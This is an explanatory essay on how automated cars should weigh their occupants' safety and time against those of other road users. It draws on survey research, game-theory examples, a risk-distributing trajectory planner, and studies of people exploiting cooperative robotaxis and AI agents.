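Most people approved of a car sacrificing its occupants when this saved many lives, and they were happy for other people's cars to do so. They were much less keen to buy such a car themselves. The fifth survey also found more support for requiring software to make this sacrifice than for requiring human drivers to, but support was still below the midpoint of the scale.

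The purchase figures come from online workers who were paid 25 cents to rate cars that nobody could buy in 2015, and who did not necessarily represent the American public. In the third survey, even the self-protective car was rated only at the middle of the scale. Much of the gap may also be due to respondents picturing a relative in the car. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), people in the same survey who imagined riding alone, which is how most drivers travel, slightly preferred the harm-minimising car.

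### Why each buyer prefers the car that is worse for everyone

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, and a small example shows the payoffs. Suppose everyone both walks and rides in an automated car, one person to a car. Each year, one car in a million must kill either its occupant or five pedestrians. The table gives one buyer's yearly risk of dying in such an event, in chances per million.

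| | Everyone else's car minimises harm | Everyone else's car protects its occupant |
|---|---|---|
| Her car minimises harm | 1 | 6 |
| Her car protects her | 0 | 5 |

A buyer lowers her own risk by 1 if she chooses the self-protective car, whatever other people buy. But if everyone chooses it, each person's risk is 5, compared with 1 if everyone buys the harm-minimising car.

The example assumes that everyone both rides in cars and walks near traffic. A person who rides everywhere and never walks near traffic has a risk of 1 if all cars minimise harm and 0 if all cars protect their occupants, so a shared rule of minimising harm would make her worse off. Someone who only walks has the opposite interest, so no rule benefits both.

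### Could a legal mandate cost lives?

Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring every car to minimise harm might cause more deaths than it prevented, because buyers who dislike the law would drive older, more dangerous cars for longer.

The strength of this argument depends on how rare forced choices are. The rarer they are, the fewer lives a mandate can save and the less delay it can justify. For example, a country might have 1,000 road deaths a year, which would fall to 100 if everyone switched to self-protective automated cars and to 90 if everyone switched to harm-minimising ones. If a mandate for harm-minimising cars delayed the switch by a year, 900 more people would die. The mandate would then save ten lives a year, so it would take 90 years to make up the loss.

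*All things equal*, a 2025 interview study of experts on automated vehicles, mentions that some researchers go further and conclude that cars should put their occupants first so that more people buy the cars.

That conclusion assumes a mandate would delay adoption, but the surveys provide little evidence of this. A fall from 59 to 21 on a rating scale can't be converted into years of delay, and Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that the gap may not last. The market has also changed, because Waymo's passengers hail a car instead of buying one and may never ask how it would handle an emergency. The argument also assumes that the new cars are much safer, which the crash record supports for Waymo but not for every company.

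### What people choose when they don't know their role

If the dilemma arises because buyers know they will be inside the car, it should weaken when they don't know whether they will be inside or outside it. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose fair rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own position in society. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, tested the effect of this reasoning in seven experiments with more than 6,000 people.

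In the vehicle scenario, participants imagined that they were equally likely to be any of ten people. Their chance of dying was 1 in 10 if the law required the car to swerve and 9 in 10 if it required the car to stay on course. People who first reasoned this way were later more likely to favour the policy that saved more lives. According to Huang and colleagues, neither anchoring on a number, thinking about probabilities, nor simply taking another person's perspective could explain the effect.

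*Moral Decision Making* objects that these exercises told people to answer from pure self-interest and gave them exact, equal odds. With equal odds, the selfish choice is always the one that saves the most lives, so the first step of the exercise reveals little about anyone's morality. The effect also carried over to a later question, which is more informative. But that question was about a policy, whereas a car buyer already knows she will be in the car.

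Rawls himself thought that people behind the veil would protect whoever ends up worst off, which can conflict with saving the most lives. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, compare the two rules in a case where driving on has a 0.9 probability of killing one pedestrian, and swerving has a 0.6 probability of killing each of three passers-by. A harm-minimising car drives on, because the expected deaths are 0.9 if it does and 1.8 if it swerves. Derek Leben's algorithm, which is based on Rawls's theory, swerves because nobody then faces a risk above 0.6. Contissa and colleagues find this hard to accept. A person equally likely to be any of the four would have a 22.5% chance of dying if the car drove on and a 45% chance if it swerved.

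*Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) reports four experiments in which 1,390 people in Germany were told to imagine being the passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. They had 15 seconds to choose whether a car shown in sketches should hit a boulder, killing those inside, or hit the pedestrians.

People in the pedestrian's role were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those in the passenger's role were the least. Willingness rose in every role as more pedestrians could be saved. In the two experiments that varied the number of pedestrians, most people in the passenger's role would give up their own life to save several others. When the researchers varied the number of passengers instead, people favoured saving the passengers more as their number rose. A fifth experiment used a questioning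 method that hides each person's answer from the researchers and found no sign that people had chosen self-sacrifice to look good.

With one life on each side, most of the German respondents sacrificed the passenger, while only 23% of the Americans surveyed had approved of doing so. The German scenes had an obstacle on one side of the road and a person on the other, so hitting the pedestrian was less like simply driving on. Country, year and wording also differed, and any of these could matter. Mayer and colleagues did not ask what people would buy, so their experiments don't test the purchase gap, but they cite Liu and Liu, who found people more willing to pay extra for a car that protects its passengers.

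### Passing between a truck and a cyclist

All these scenarios assume that the car knows who will die. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises an objection that the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids made in 2016. Real emergencies unfold over time and their outcomes are uncertain, so they require managing risk rather than choosing a victim. Forced choices between victims are also likely to be very rare. Bonnefon and colleagues accept this, but reply that with millions of cars, even unlikely events will happen, and that programmers need a rule in any case. That is true, but a rule such as "brake as hard as possible and stay in lane" would not require comparing lives.

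Patrick Lin gives a better reason to care about the question. He argues that ordinary design decisions, such as how hard to brake, how much distance to keep and how to pass a cyclist, already divide risk among road users (reported in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving*).

For example, an automated car might pass between a truck in the next lane and a cyclist at the kerb. Moving away from the truck would bring it closer to the cyclist. Suppose that, on a harm scale from 0 to 1, a scrape with the truck would score 0.2 for the car's occupant and a collision with the car would score 0.6 for the cyclist. The truck driver is hardly at risk. Multiplying each harm by the number of collisions per million passes gives the risks in the table.

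| Position | Collisions with truck | Collisions with cyclist | Occupant's risk | Cyclist's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cyclist | 1 | 6 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Near the truck | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

When passing between a truck and a cyclist, a self-protective car drives nearer the cyclist, while a harm-minimising car stays in the middle. A car designed to make the risks to its occupants and the cyclist as equal as possible would drive nearer the truck. The cars differ in this way on every such pass, even when nobody is killed. The car could also wait behind the cyclist, which would remove most of the risk but take longer.

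*All things equal* says that a Google patent describes a car that positions itself in its lane to reduce its own risk. The patent does not show that any car drives this way. The paper also repeats a well-known report that Mercedes-Benz would put occupants first. Daimler, the carmaker's parent company, said that the report misrepresented a statement and that the company had made no such decision.

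### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that makes this division explicitly. At each step it generates many possible paths and calculates, for each path, the risk to every road user it has detected. The risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do:

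$$R=\max_t\; p(t)\,H(t)$$

The planner takes the highest value along the path because the chances of hitting the same person at successive moments are not independent. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go and how uncertain that is. The harm depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's speed. For road user A hit by B,

$$\Delta v_A=\frac{v_{rel}}{1+m_A/m_B}$$

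where m is mass and v_rel is how fast the two are moving relative to each other, which depends on both their speeds and the angle between their directions. If a car of 1,500 kg at 12 m/s runs into a cyclist of 90 kg, bicycle included, who is riding the same way at 5 m/s, the cyclist's speed changes by 6.6 m/s and the car's by 0.4 m/s. A formula fitted to American crash records then converts the change into a probability of serious injury, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. It ignores age, sex and damage to property.

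The planner first sets aside any path whose risk exceeds a maximum acceptable level, provided that a safer one exists. If overtaking a cyclist is too risky, for instance, the car stays behind. It then ranks the remaining paths by comfort, progress and a risk cost, which is

$$J_{risk}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-w_BJ_R$$

J_B is the average risk, so minimising it minimises the total risk. J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. J_M is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power that reduces its influence. J_R discounts the risk to people responsible for the danger, such as someone who breaks a traffic rule. The weights w determine how much each principle counts.

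In the truck example, J_M is the same in all three positions, because the worst outcome is always a collision with the cyclist at the same speed. With equal weights and nobody at fault, the other two terms add up to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 in the middle and 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 near the truck. The planner therefore drives near the truck, where the total risk is slightly higher but more evenly divided.

The equality term can also make the planner increase one person's risk without helping anyone. If the cyclist's risk is 0.6 and the occupant's is 0.1, raising the occupant's to 0.3 adds 0.1 to the average but reduces the difference between them by 0.2, so the cost falls. Philosophers call this levelling down. In this two-person case, a designer can prevent it by giving equality less than half the weight of total risk.

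Geisslinger and colleagues intend that endangering a person who is at fault should never lower the planner's cost. But their published formula divides the total risk by the number of road users and does not divide the responsibility discount. With ten road users, a person who is more than 10% responsible would count negatively in these two terms, so the planner could lower its cost by putting that person at more risk. Dividing both terms by the same number would fix this.

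### What the simulations showed

Geisslinger and colleagues ran three planners through 2,000 simulated scenarios. The ethical planner gave its principles equal weight, the selfish one minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard one ignored risk. They compared the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The car's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, but the risk to others was significantly lower under the ethical one, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Pedestrians and cyclists still had the highest risk.

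This suggests that a self-protective planner can impose considerable risk on other people for very little benefit to its occupants. But the ethical planner had an advantage, because it minimises the same risk scores that the researchers used to judge it. The simulated accidents are a more independent test, and in them the harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents.

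The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. The risk model covered only errors in predicting what other road users would do, not faults in the car's sensors or steering.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) adds that risk depends on who is estimating it. The car's estimate uses its own plan, which a cyclist has to guess, so a pass that is safe by the car's estimate may look dangerous to her, and she may react to what she fears the car will do. The paper's planner can minimise risk from any road user's perspective. The paper finds that other road users' estimates generally differ from the car's, and that reducing the car's own risk may increase theirs.

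### One setting for everyone, or a choice for each owner

In the truck example, moving from the middle of the gap towards the cyclist reduces the occupant's risk by 0.2 and increases the cyclist's by 2.4. Every owner would gain by choosing a car that does this, so the social dilemma arises in ordinary overtaking as well as in emergencies.

In 2017, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued that the state should impose one ethics setting on all cars. Bracanović sets out their reasoning in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*. If owners can choose, even those who start with a harm-minimising setting will switch to a selfish one when they notice that selfish owners are taking advantage of them. Eventually every car protects its own occupants first and more people die, as in the bottom right of the payoff table. Gogoll and Müller want an industry standard that requires manufacturers to minimise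 the harm to everyone affected.

Some owners might refuse to switch on principle, since switching would lower their risk by only one in a million in that table. But an owner's choice of setting can't protect her when she is a pedestrian, because her safety then depends on other people's cars. A common rule can protect her, and this part of the argument doesn't depend on everyone being selfish.

Contissa and colleagues would leave the choice to the passenger, who turns a knob between altruistic, impartial and egoistic. In the continuous version, the passenger's life has weight x and another person's has weight 1 − x. The car swerves, putting its passenger at risk, when

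$$x\,p_{passenger}<(1-x)\,p_{other}$$

where each p is the probability that the person dies if the car chooses the action that endangers them. At x = 0.6, which corresponds to a social value orientation angle of about 34 degrees, a car whose passenger has a 50% chance of dying if it swerves will do so to spare someone a 90% chance, because 0.30 is less than 0.36. If the other person's chance of dying is 70%, the car drives on, although an impartial car would still swerve.

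Their main argument is about liability. A driver who saves her own life by harming someone else can often plead necessity. A programmer is not in danger, so it is doubtful that the same defence would cover software that deliberately sacrifices many people to save one. If the passenger sets the knob, the person making the choice is also the one whose life is at stake. Contissa and colleagues also think that people would accept automated cars more readily if they could choose, which would address the worry about slow adoption. Tesla's driving profiles already offer a choice, but only over driving style, such as speed and lane changes.

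The knob alone does nothing to resolve the social dilemma. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, which would work like the toll on the congested road. With the numbers in the payoff table and compensation of £2 million per death, the self-protective setting would add £10 a year to the premium and spare the owner a risk worth £2 at the same valuation. An owner who compared only these two amounts would choose the harm-minimising setting, but many parents would willingly pay the £10.

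Extreme settings are a further problem. If a passenger values her own life 99 times as highly as another person's, the car will kill someone for certain to spare her a 2% risk of death. Contissa and colleagues accept that the law would have to limit such selfishness, and that a manufacturer should be liable if its knob allows an illegal choice. Such a limit would bring the two proposals closer together, because everyone would have to meet a common minimum and owners could only choose to be more considerate. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) examines the separate question of what the law should require, in the context of Germany's 2021 act on automated driving.

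Bracanović rejects both owner-chosen and mandatory settings. He argues that owners would mostly choose selfish settings, while a mandatory setting would take a moral decision away from the individual and use some people merely as a means of saving others. He compares a mandatory setting to a lottery that kills healthy people for their organs, which could save lives overall but would leave everyone afraid. He thinks cars should have no rule for choosing one life over another.

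This may work in an emergency, where a car could just brake. It does not help with the truck and the cyclist, because the car has to take some position in its lane. If nobody decides how much the cyclist's risk should count, the weights that engineers chose for progress, comfort and collisions will determine it.

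## Will other road users take advantage of a considerate car?

Once people know how much weight an automated car gives to their time and safety, they can change their behaviour to benefit from it. A driver who expects the car to let her in has less reason to wait her turn, and a pedestrian who expects it to stop has less reason to wait on the kerb. If enough people stop waiting, the car's passengers and everyone queuing behind it lose time.

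### The game of chicken

Game theorists study such encounters as the game of chicken, named after a contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose a parked lorry narrows the road, and a driver and an automated car approach from opposite directions. If both slow down, they squeeze past each other. If only one pushes on, it gets through quickly while the other has to stop. If both push on, they crash. The points in the table come from an experiment in *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021), and the driver's points are listed first.

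| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driver yields | 70, 70 | 20, 100 |
| Driver goes | 100, 20 | 0, 0 |

If the car yields with probability q, going is better for the driver when

$$100q>70q+20(1-q),\quad\text{that is, when}\quad q>0.4$$

A driver who cares only about her own points will go every time if she knows that the car always yields. She gets 100 points and the car gets 20.

A car with a social value orientation (SVO) angle φ above 31 degrees always yields in this game. If the driver goes, the car avoids a crash by yielding. If the driver yields, the car scores 70 cos φ + 70 sin φ for yielding and 100 cos φ + 20 sin φ for going, so yielding scores higher once tan φ exceeds 0.6.

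Drivers can exploit an ego-centric car too, because 20 points is also a better outcome for it than a crash. Any car with a large collision penalty will give way to a driver who has clearly committed to going. Unlike the ego-centric car, the considerate car also yields to drivers who would have yielded to it.

Drivers can also take advantage of a car that gives weight to their braking, by speeding up so that they would have to brake harder if it pulled out. In the earlier motorway example, a car with a politeness factor of 0.4 would pull out in front of a driver approaching at 30 m/s. If she were doing 32 m/s at the same distance, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) would predict that she loses 3.2 m/s² of acceleration instead of 2.0, and the car would stay behind the lorry. With a politeness factor of 0, it would pull out in both cases.

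### Pedestrians who expect the car to stop

For a pedestrian, a collision is so much worse than a delay that even a small doubt about whether the driver will stop matters. Suppose crossing now saves her ten seconds, and she would give up a million seconds to avoid being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the driver fails to stop is below 10 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. She can rarely be that sure of a human driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone.

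Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that automated cars would remove the doubt about whether a car will brake. Pedestrians could then cross "with impunity", cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and automated cars might cut in front of each other because each could count on the other to brake. Cars would travel slowly in dense city centres, so more people would walk or cycle.

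His argument assumes that the cars obey the law, are never distracted, and have enough room to brake. He also has in mind a city where most cars are automated. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, he adds that pedestrians must be able to tell which cars are automated.

Few streets meet these conditions today. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi may still face a human driver in the next lane. Robotaxis don't always stop either, as the Washington Post columnist found at his own crosswalk. A quarter of the 30 San Francisco school crossing guards interviewed by NBC News reported a close call with a driverless Waymo, according to 404 Media.

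Millard-Ball points out that pedestrians now usually give way to cars even when pedestrians have the right of way. If automated cars let them use that right, the cars lose only time they should not have gained, so some of what he predicts would not be exploitation. A pedestrian who steps out where cars have priority is taking advantage of the car, though even then she may save more time than its passengers lose.

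Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes three possible futures. In the first, pedestrians dominate city centres. In the second, governments respond with fences and fines, and hold pedestrians who break the law liable for collisions. In the third, people keep driving themselves because a human driver can still make pedestrians wait. This third future would be a perverse result of making cars considerate, since it would leave more of the road to less considerate drivers.

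### How people treat cooperative machines

Millard-Ball's pedestrians cross because they are confident that the car will stop. Karpus and colleagues tested whether people also have fewer scruples about taking advantage of a machine than of a person. They recruited people online to play short games for money against either an anonymous person or an AI system. In the game of chicken, 204 people each made one choice without knowing what the other player would do. The AI cooperated as often as human players had.

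In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The Reciprocity game also ends with one player deciding whether to repay the other for a kindness that involved risk.

| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken, all players | 69% | 56% |
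| Chicken, players who expected the other to yield | 73% | 57% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 43% | 22% |

People expected the AI to behave no worse than a human. In the game of chicken, 70% expected the AI to yield and 67% expected a human to. With either opponent, players earned about 69 points on average by going and about 55 by yielding. Many players therefore gave up money to be considerate, but fewer did so for the AI than for a human. In the Reciprocity game, those who exploited the AI also felt less guilty than those who exploited a person.

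The evidence from the game of Chicken is weaker than that from the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and got a p-value of 0.025; a two-sided test would give about 0.05. When they repeated the game with 214 people and different descriptions of the AI, more people yielded and the exploitation was less marked. They suggest this was because people were more cautious during the pandemic.

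The Trust result may be more relevant to some encounters on the road. A driver who sees that an automated car has already stopped, although it was the car's turn, knows that going first is safe. But participants in the games chose between abstract symbols, nobody could be hurt, and in the original games nobody received the AI's earnings. A robotaxi often carries a passenger who loses time when the car waits, and other studies have found that people share more with a computer when another person gets the money. Researchers could check whether drivers treat empty robotaxis worse than occupied ones.

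People's readiness to exploit machines may also vary between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 from the earlier American experiments. The comparison covered the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a selfish choice always earns more, but not chicken. As second players in Trust, 56% of the Japanese participants cooperated with the AI, compared with 34% of the Americans. Japanese players who exploited the AI rated their guilt at 2.5 out of 6 on average, while Americans rated theirs at 0.7.

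Some Japanese players did exploit the AI. Across both games, among those who could exploit a partner they knew or expected to be cooperative, 61% cooperated with the AI, compared with 69% with a human. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size. There is better evidence that Japanese players exploit AI less than Americans do, at least in the Trust game. Karpus and colleagues suggest that robotaxis may therefore succeed in Tokyo before New York, but that is a large extrapolation from a game with stars on a screen.

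### When software removes the risk of a crash

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 150 pairs of people remotely drive small physical robot cars towards each other on a single-lane road. A car that drove off the road to let the other pass slowed by 75%, and players earned up to $1.50 a round for arriving quickly. Each pair played ten rounds, so they could take turns giving way.

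Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, while others swerved automatically at the last moment. With automatic steering, two drivers who both go straight no longer crash. If the automatic swerve takes no more time than a deliberate one, a driver gains nothing by giving way early.

| Without messages | One driver gave way | Drivers took turns |
|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 34.6% of rounds | 5.3% |
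| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% |

When players could send the messages "Go ahead" and "Thank you!", turn-taking rose to 24.7% of rounds with manual driving and 32.0% with automatic braking. With automatic steering alone, it stayed at zero. Another 15 pairs drove with automatic steering for five rounds and then without it. They did not give way significantly more often once it was off, although with so few pairs the experiment could have missed a moderate recovery. If the effect carries over to real roads, drivers who get used to pushing past robotaxis may also become less considerate to each other.

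The experiment shows that people give way less when software prevents the crash, as a car that always yields does for everyone it meets. Players with automatic steering still finished 2.5 seconds sooner on average than those driving manually, and earned more. The experiment does not test how people treat an automated car, because both drivers in each pair were human and had the same assistance.

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 240 people, compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. People cooperated more when the cars were physical, but automatic steering outweighed that effect. This makes it less likely that the first result came from participants treating the experiment as a video game.

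### What happens on real roads

Some people openly say they take advantage of robotaxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* describes a video posted by a woman who says she goes ahead of Waymos at stop signs even when it is not her turn, because they wait longer. Bindley likened Waymo's newly assertive cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of, although Waymo's own reasons for the change were its expansion and the disruption that passive cars cause.

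The best field evidence is the study by Alhuraish and colleagues, who describe it as the first direct comparison of its kind in a large set of natural recordings. It found shorter gaps ahead of Waymos, as one would expect if people relied on the car to brake, though differences in speed may explain part of the result. The gaps don't show whether people cut in ahead of Waymos more often. To measure that, researchers would need to count the opportunities that drivers passed up.

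Waymo made its cars more assertive in 2025, which allows another test. If drivers had been exploiting the cars' polite driving, they should have cut in less often, or left longer gaps, after the change. Comparing the same streets before and after could show this, provided traffic had not changed for other reasons.

Much of the evidence on pedestrians concerns what they say they would do. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians judge gaps between automated trucks, summarises a survey of 493 people in Australia by Zhao and colleagues. Respondents were more willing to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones, and they thought it less dangerous. Answering a questionnaire carries no risk, so people may be more careful at the kerb.

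### Harassment

Some people interfere with robotaxis for reasons other than getting somewhere sooner. Fortune (2023) reported that in July 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel placed traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise cars to disable them, in protest at the companies' expansion in San Francisco. 404 Media describes men harassing a woman riding in a driverless Waymo, and cites reports of people kicking or standing on the cars.

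These acts also depend on the car's caution, since a car that stops for anyone in front of it can leave a passenger stranded. But changing the weight the car gives to other people's time would do little to prevent them. A protester with a cone wants the car to stop, so she gains nothing from being let through first. No acceptable car would drive at people to escape, either. Police, remote staff and the passenger's ability to call for help matter more. Counting such incidents as evidence of opportunism would also make ordinary drivers and pedestrians look more selfish than they are.

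### Being firm some of the time

A car can discourage opportunism by yielding often but not always. Soni and Fox (2026) tested this with a small one-person vehicle in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. As the vehicle and a pedestrian approached the same point, the software repeatedly chose at random between full speed and half speed. In the underlying model, slowing becomes more likely as the two get closer, but there is always some chance that the vehicle keeps going.

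Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings, and the pedestrian went first in 57% of the conflicts. For safety, the vehicle never exceeded 0.2 m/s, people had to walk in tiny steps, and a person on board could cut the power. This person had to stop the vehicle in three crossings, and the pedestrians later said they had been deliberately testing the safeguard. The experiment did not include a vehicle that always yielded for comparison, so it does not show that firmness made people more considerate.

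Another drawback of the threat is that the car must sometimes carry it out. If waiting delays a pedestrian by w seconds, and she considers being hit as bad as a delay of U seconds, the car must hold its course in at least w/U of encounters to deter her from stepping out. If w is ten and U is a million, that is 1 in 100,000 encounters. If people stepped out a million times anyway, the car would hit ten of them.

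Soni and Fox suggest that the car could use a milder penalty, the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close. If a pedestrian disliked this as much as losing 30 seconds, the car would have to do it in a third of encounters to deter them from saving ten seconds. Their participants behaved as if it were only as bad as losing about 3 seconds, so even doing it every time would not deter them. Deterring people through fear or discomfort brings back the pushing that courtesy was meant to remove.

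### Treating people as they treat the car

A more selective car would be more considerate to people who wait their turn than to those who push in. This strategy, called conditional cooperation, works best when the same parties meet repeatedly. A driver seldom meets the same robotaxi twice, but the cars in a fleet could share a record of each driver's behaviour.

In the game above, pushing past a yielding car gains her 30 points. If the fleet recognises her at the next encounter and its car goes first, she gets 20 points instead of 70, a loss of 50. Pushing past therefore leaves her worse off on average once the chance of recognition exceeds 60%. That threshold falls to 20% if the fleet does this at each of the next three encounters.

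*Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) proposes punishing drivers who force cautious cars to yield, and reports that this worked in an experiment with human participants. But on a road, the punished driver can push again, and the automated car will still brake to avoid a crash. If the automated car punishes a driver by going first, it also delays anyone behind her, and it may punish someone who misread the situation or borrowed the offender's car. A fleet would also have to track individual drivers, which many people would object to.

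The car could instead withhold favours from a driver who takes advantage of it. It would still brake for her and respect her right of way, but it would not slow down to open a gap when it had priority. She would be no worse off than with a car that simply follows the rules. The car could also do this without a record of past behaviour, by no longer offering its place to a driver who is already forcing her way in and has room to wait.

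### Clearer signals

Some drivers who appear to take advantage of a considerate car may just be confused. *Walking with Robots* (2026) describes earlier research in which self-driving cars seemed to wait for another car and then set off just as it moved. Neither side could tell who was going, so both got stuck. A driver who goes first in such a stand-off has not necessarily taken advantage of anyone. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* points out that road users negotiate through movement as well as horns and lights, so steady braking or a prompt start may show a car's intentions more clearly than an extra display.

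Clear signals add no burden, but they help only people who are willing to cooperate. In the experiment by Shirado and colleagues, messages increased turn-taking when drivers had a reason to give way, but not when automatic steering removed that reason. An opportunist who sees a clear signal that the car will yield also learns that it is safe to go.

Designers could make automated cars hard to recognise. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which machines could get people to cooperate as long as the people didn't know they were dealing with a machine. But they warn that disguise might backfire, because people who suspect that anyone could be a machine may start to exploit humans as well. Disguise would also make it harder for pedestrians to know what to expect from a car.

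### Enforcing the rules

Governments could also penalise people who take a turn that isn't theirs. The gain from pushing in is usually so small that modest enforcement could outweigh it. Saving three seconds is worth less than 2 pence to someone who values an hour at £20, so a £100 fine would cancel the gain if police caught one offender in 6,000. Most people don't make this calculation, but a reputation for enforcement could still change their habits. Robotaxis' cameras could supply the evidence, though this would reduce everyone's privacy somewhat.

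This leaves considerate drivers alone, as long as the rules are fair. In *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Michieli and Badia (2018) also suggest that cities may need new traffic rules once pedestrians can count on cars to avoid them. But rules written to keep automated cars moving could take priority away from pedestrians. The fences in Millard-Ball's second future would make every pedestrian walk further to cross, including those who had always waited for a gap.

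## Who should decide how much other road users count?

Traffic rules can govern how people behave around automated cars, but somebody also has to choose how much weight the cars give to other road users. Passengers would probably prefer a lower weight than would the drivers who have to brake for the cars. So far, the companies developing the cars have mostly made this choice.

### Passengers pay and other road users don't

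Suppose a robotaxi company could switch its cars to a pushier setting that saves each passenger a minute per ride. If passengers value a minute at 30 cents, the company can charge them up to 30 cents more. On each ride, the setting also delays 40 other drivers by 3 seconds each, or two minutes in total. At the same value of time, that delay costs them 60 cents, so passengers, drivers and the company together are 30 cents worse off, but the company still profits. The other drivers can't take their business elsewhere because they were never customers, and few people would complain about 3 seconds.

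The feedback that companies collect has the same bias. Knox and colleagues suggest that whether passengers use a service again may be a better measure of their experience than a survey. That may well be true, but this measure leaves out the experience of the driver behind, who isn't a passenger.

A large fleet does have some reason to care, because its cars also get stuck behind each other. In the slip-road merge, the car gains 4 seconds and the drivers behind lose 5. If a share s of those drivers' lost time belongs to the company's own passengers, merging pays as long as

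$$4>5s,\quad\text{that is, when}\quad s<80\%$$

A company with a tenth of the traffic would count only half a second of the 5 that others lose.

### Leaving it to the manufacturer

The best argument for letting manufacturers decide is that only they can see how a weight works inside their software. For example, the effect of a social value orientation (SVO) angle depends on the units of the reward, so an outsider who picked the angle without knowing the rest of the reward could easily get it wrong. The manufacturer can test the result and correct a mistake in every car with one update.

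Courtesy may sometimes benefit the courteous vehicle too. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV) considering courtesy, ethics* found that it could do so in simulated traffic, particularly when traffic was heavy.

But a manufacturer has little reason to make its cars more courteous than is profitable. Waymo did want to stop its cars from disrupting traffic, which suggests that companies respond when the burden on other road users is visible. A few seconds lost by many drivers are much harder to see. Even a company that wanted to be fair would lack an accepted test of whether it was. Knox and colleagues found no research on measuring how well a reward matches the interests of everyone it affects.

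### Letting passengers choose

Passengers know things the manufacturer doesn't, such as whether they are about to miss a train. Knox and colleagues suggest that passengers could choose to tell the car when arriving matters a great deal to them. If this is free, though, a passenger who is only slightly late has an incentive to claim an emergency. Charging for priority would discourage false claims, but it would also let richer passengers push in more often.

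People may be more generous than this suggests when they choose in advance. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) compared how people facing a social dilemma program an automated vehicle with how they would act if they were driving. The computerised experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

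People cooperated more when they programmed the vehicle, which surprised the researchers. Gratch explains in the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* that earlier work on human go-betweens had led them to expect people to be more selfish when acting through a machine. They think short-term selfish rewards stand out less when people program a machine. A driver at a junction can see the gap that would save her 4 seconds, while someone choosing a setting at home is more likely to think about how everyone should drive.

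*The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation when people programmed a vehicle beforehand. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups facing a shared risk cooperated more and succeeded more often when an artificial agent played on each person's behalf. The effect was weaker in groups that mixed people and agents, which are closer to a road where most drivers are still human. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) raises a practical worry, since a passenger may choose a setting that does not do quite what she intended.

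If de Melo and colleagues are right about the cause, a company should ask passengers for their preference before the ride and not let them change it in traffic, because a control within reach, like the one for Tesla's speed profiles, draws their attention back to the immediate reward. Passengers may also become less generous over time, since the researchers found that personal experience influences how people program their machines. Someone who chose a considerate setting and keeps losing their place in traffic might choose a less considerate one next time.

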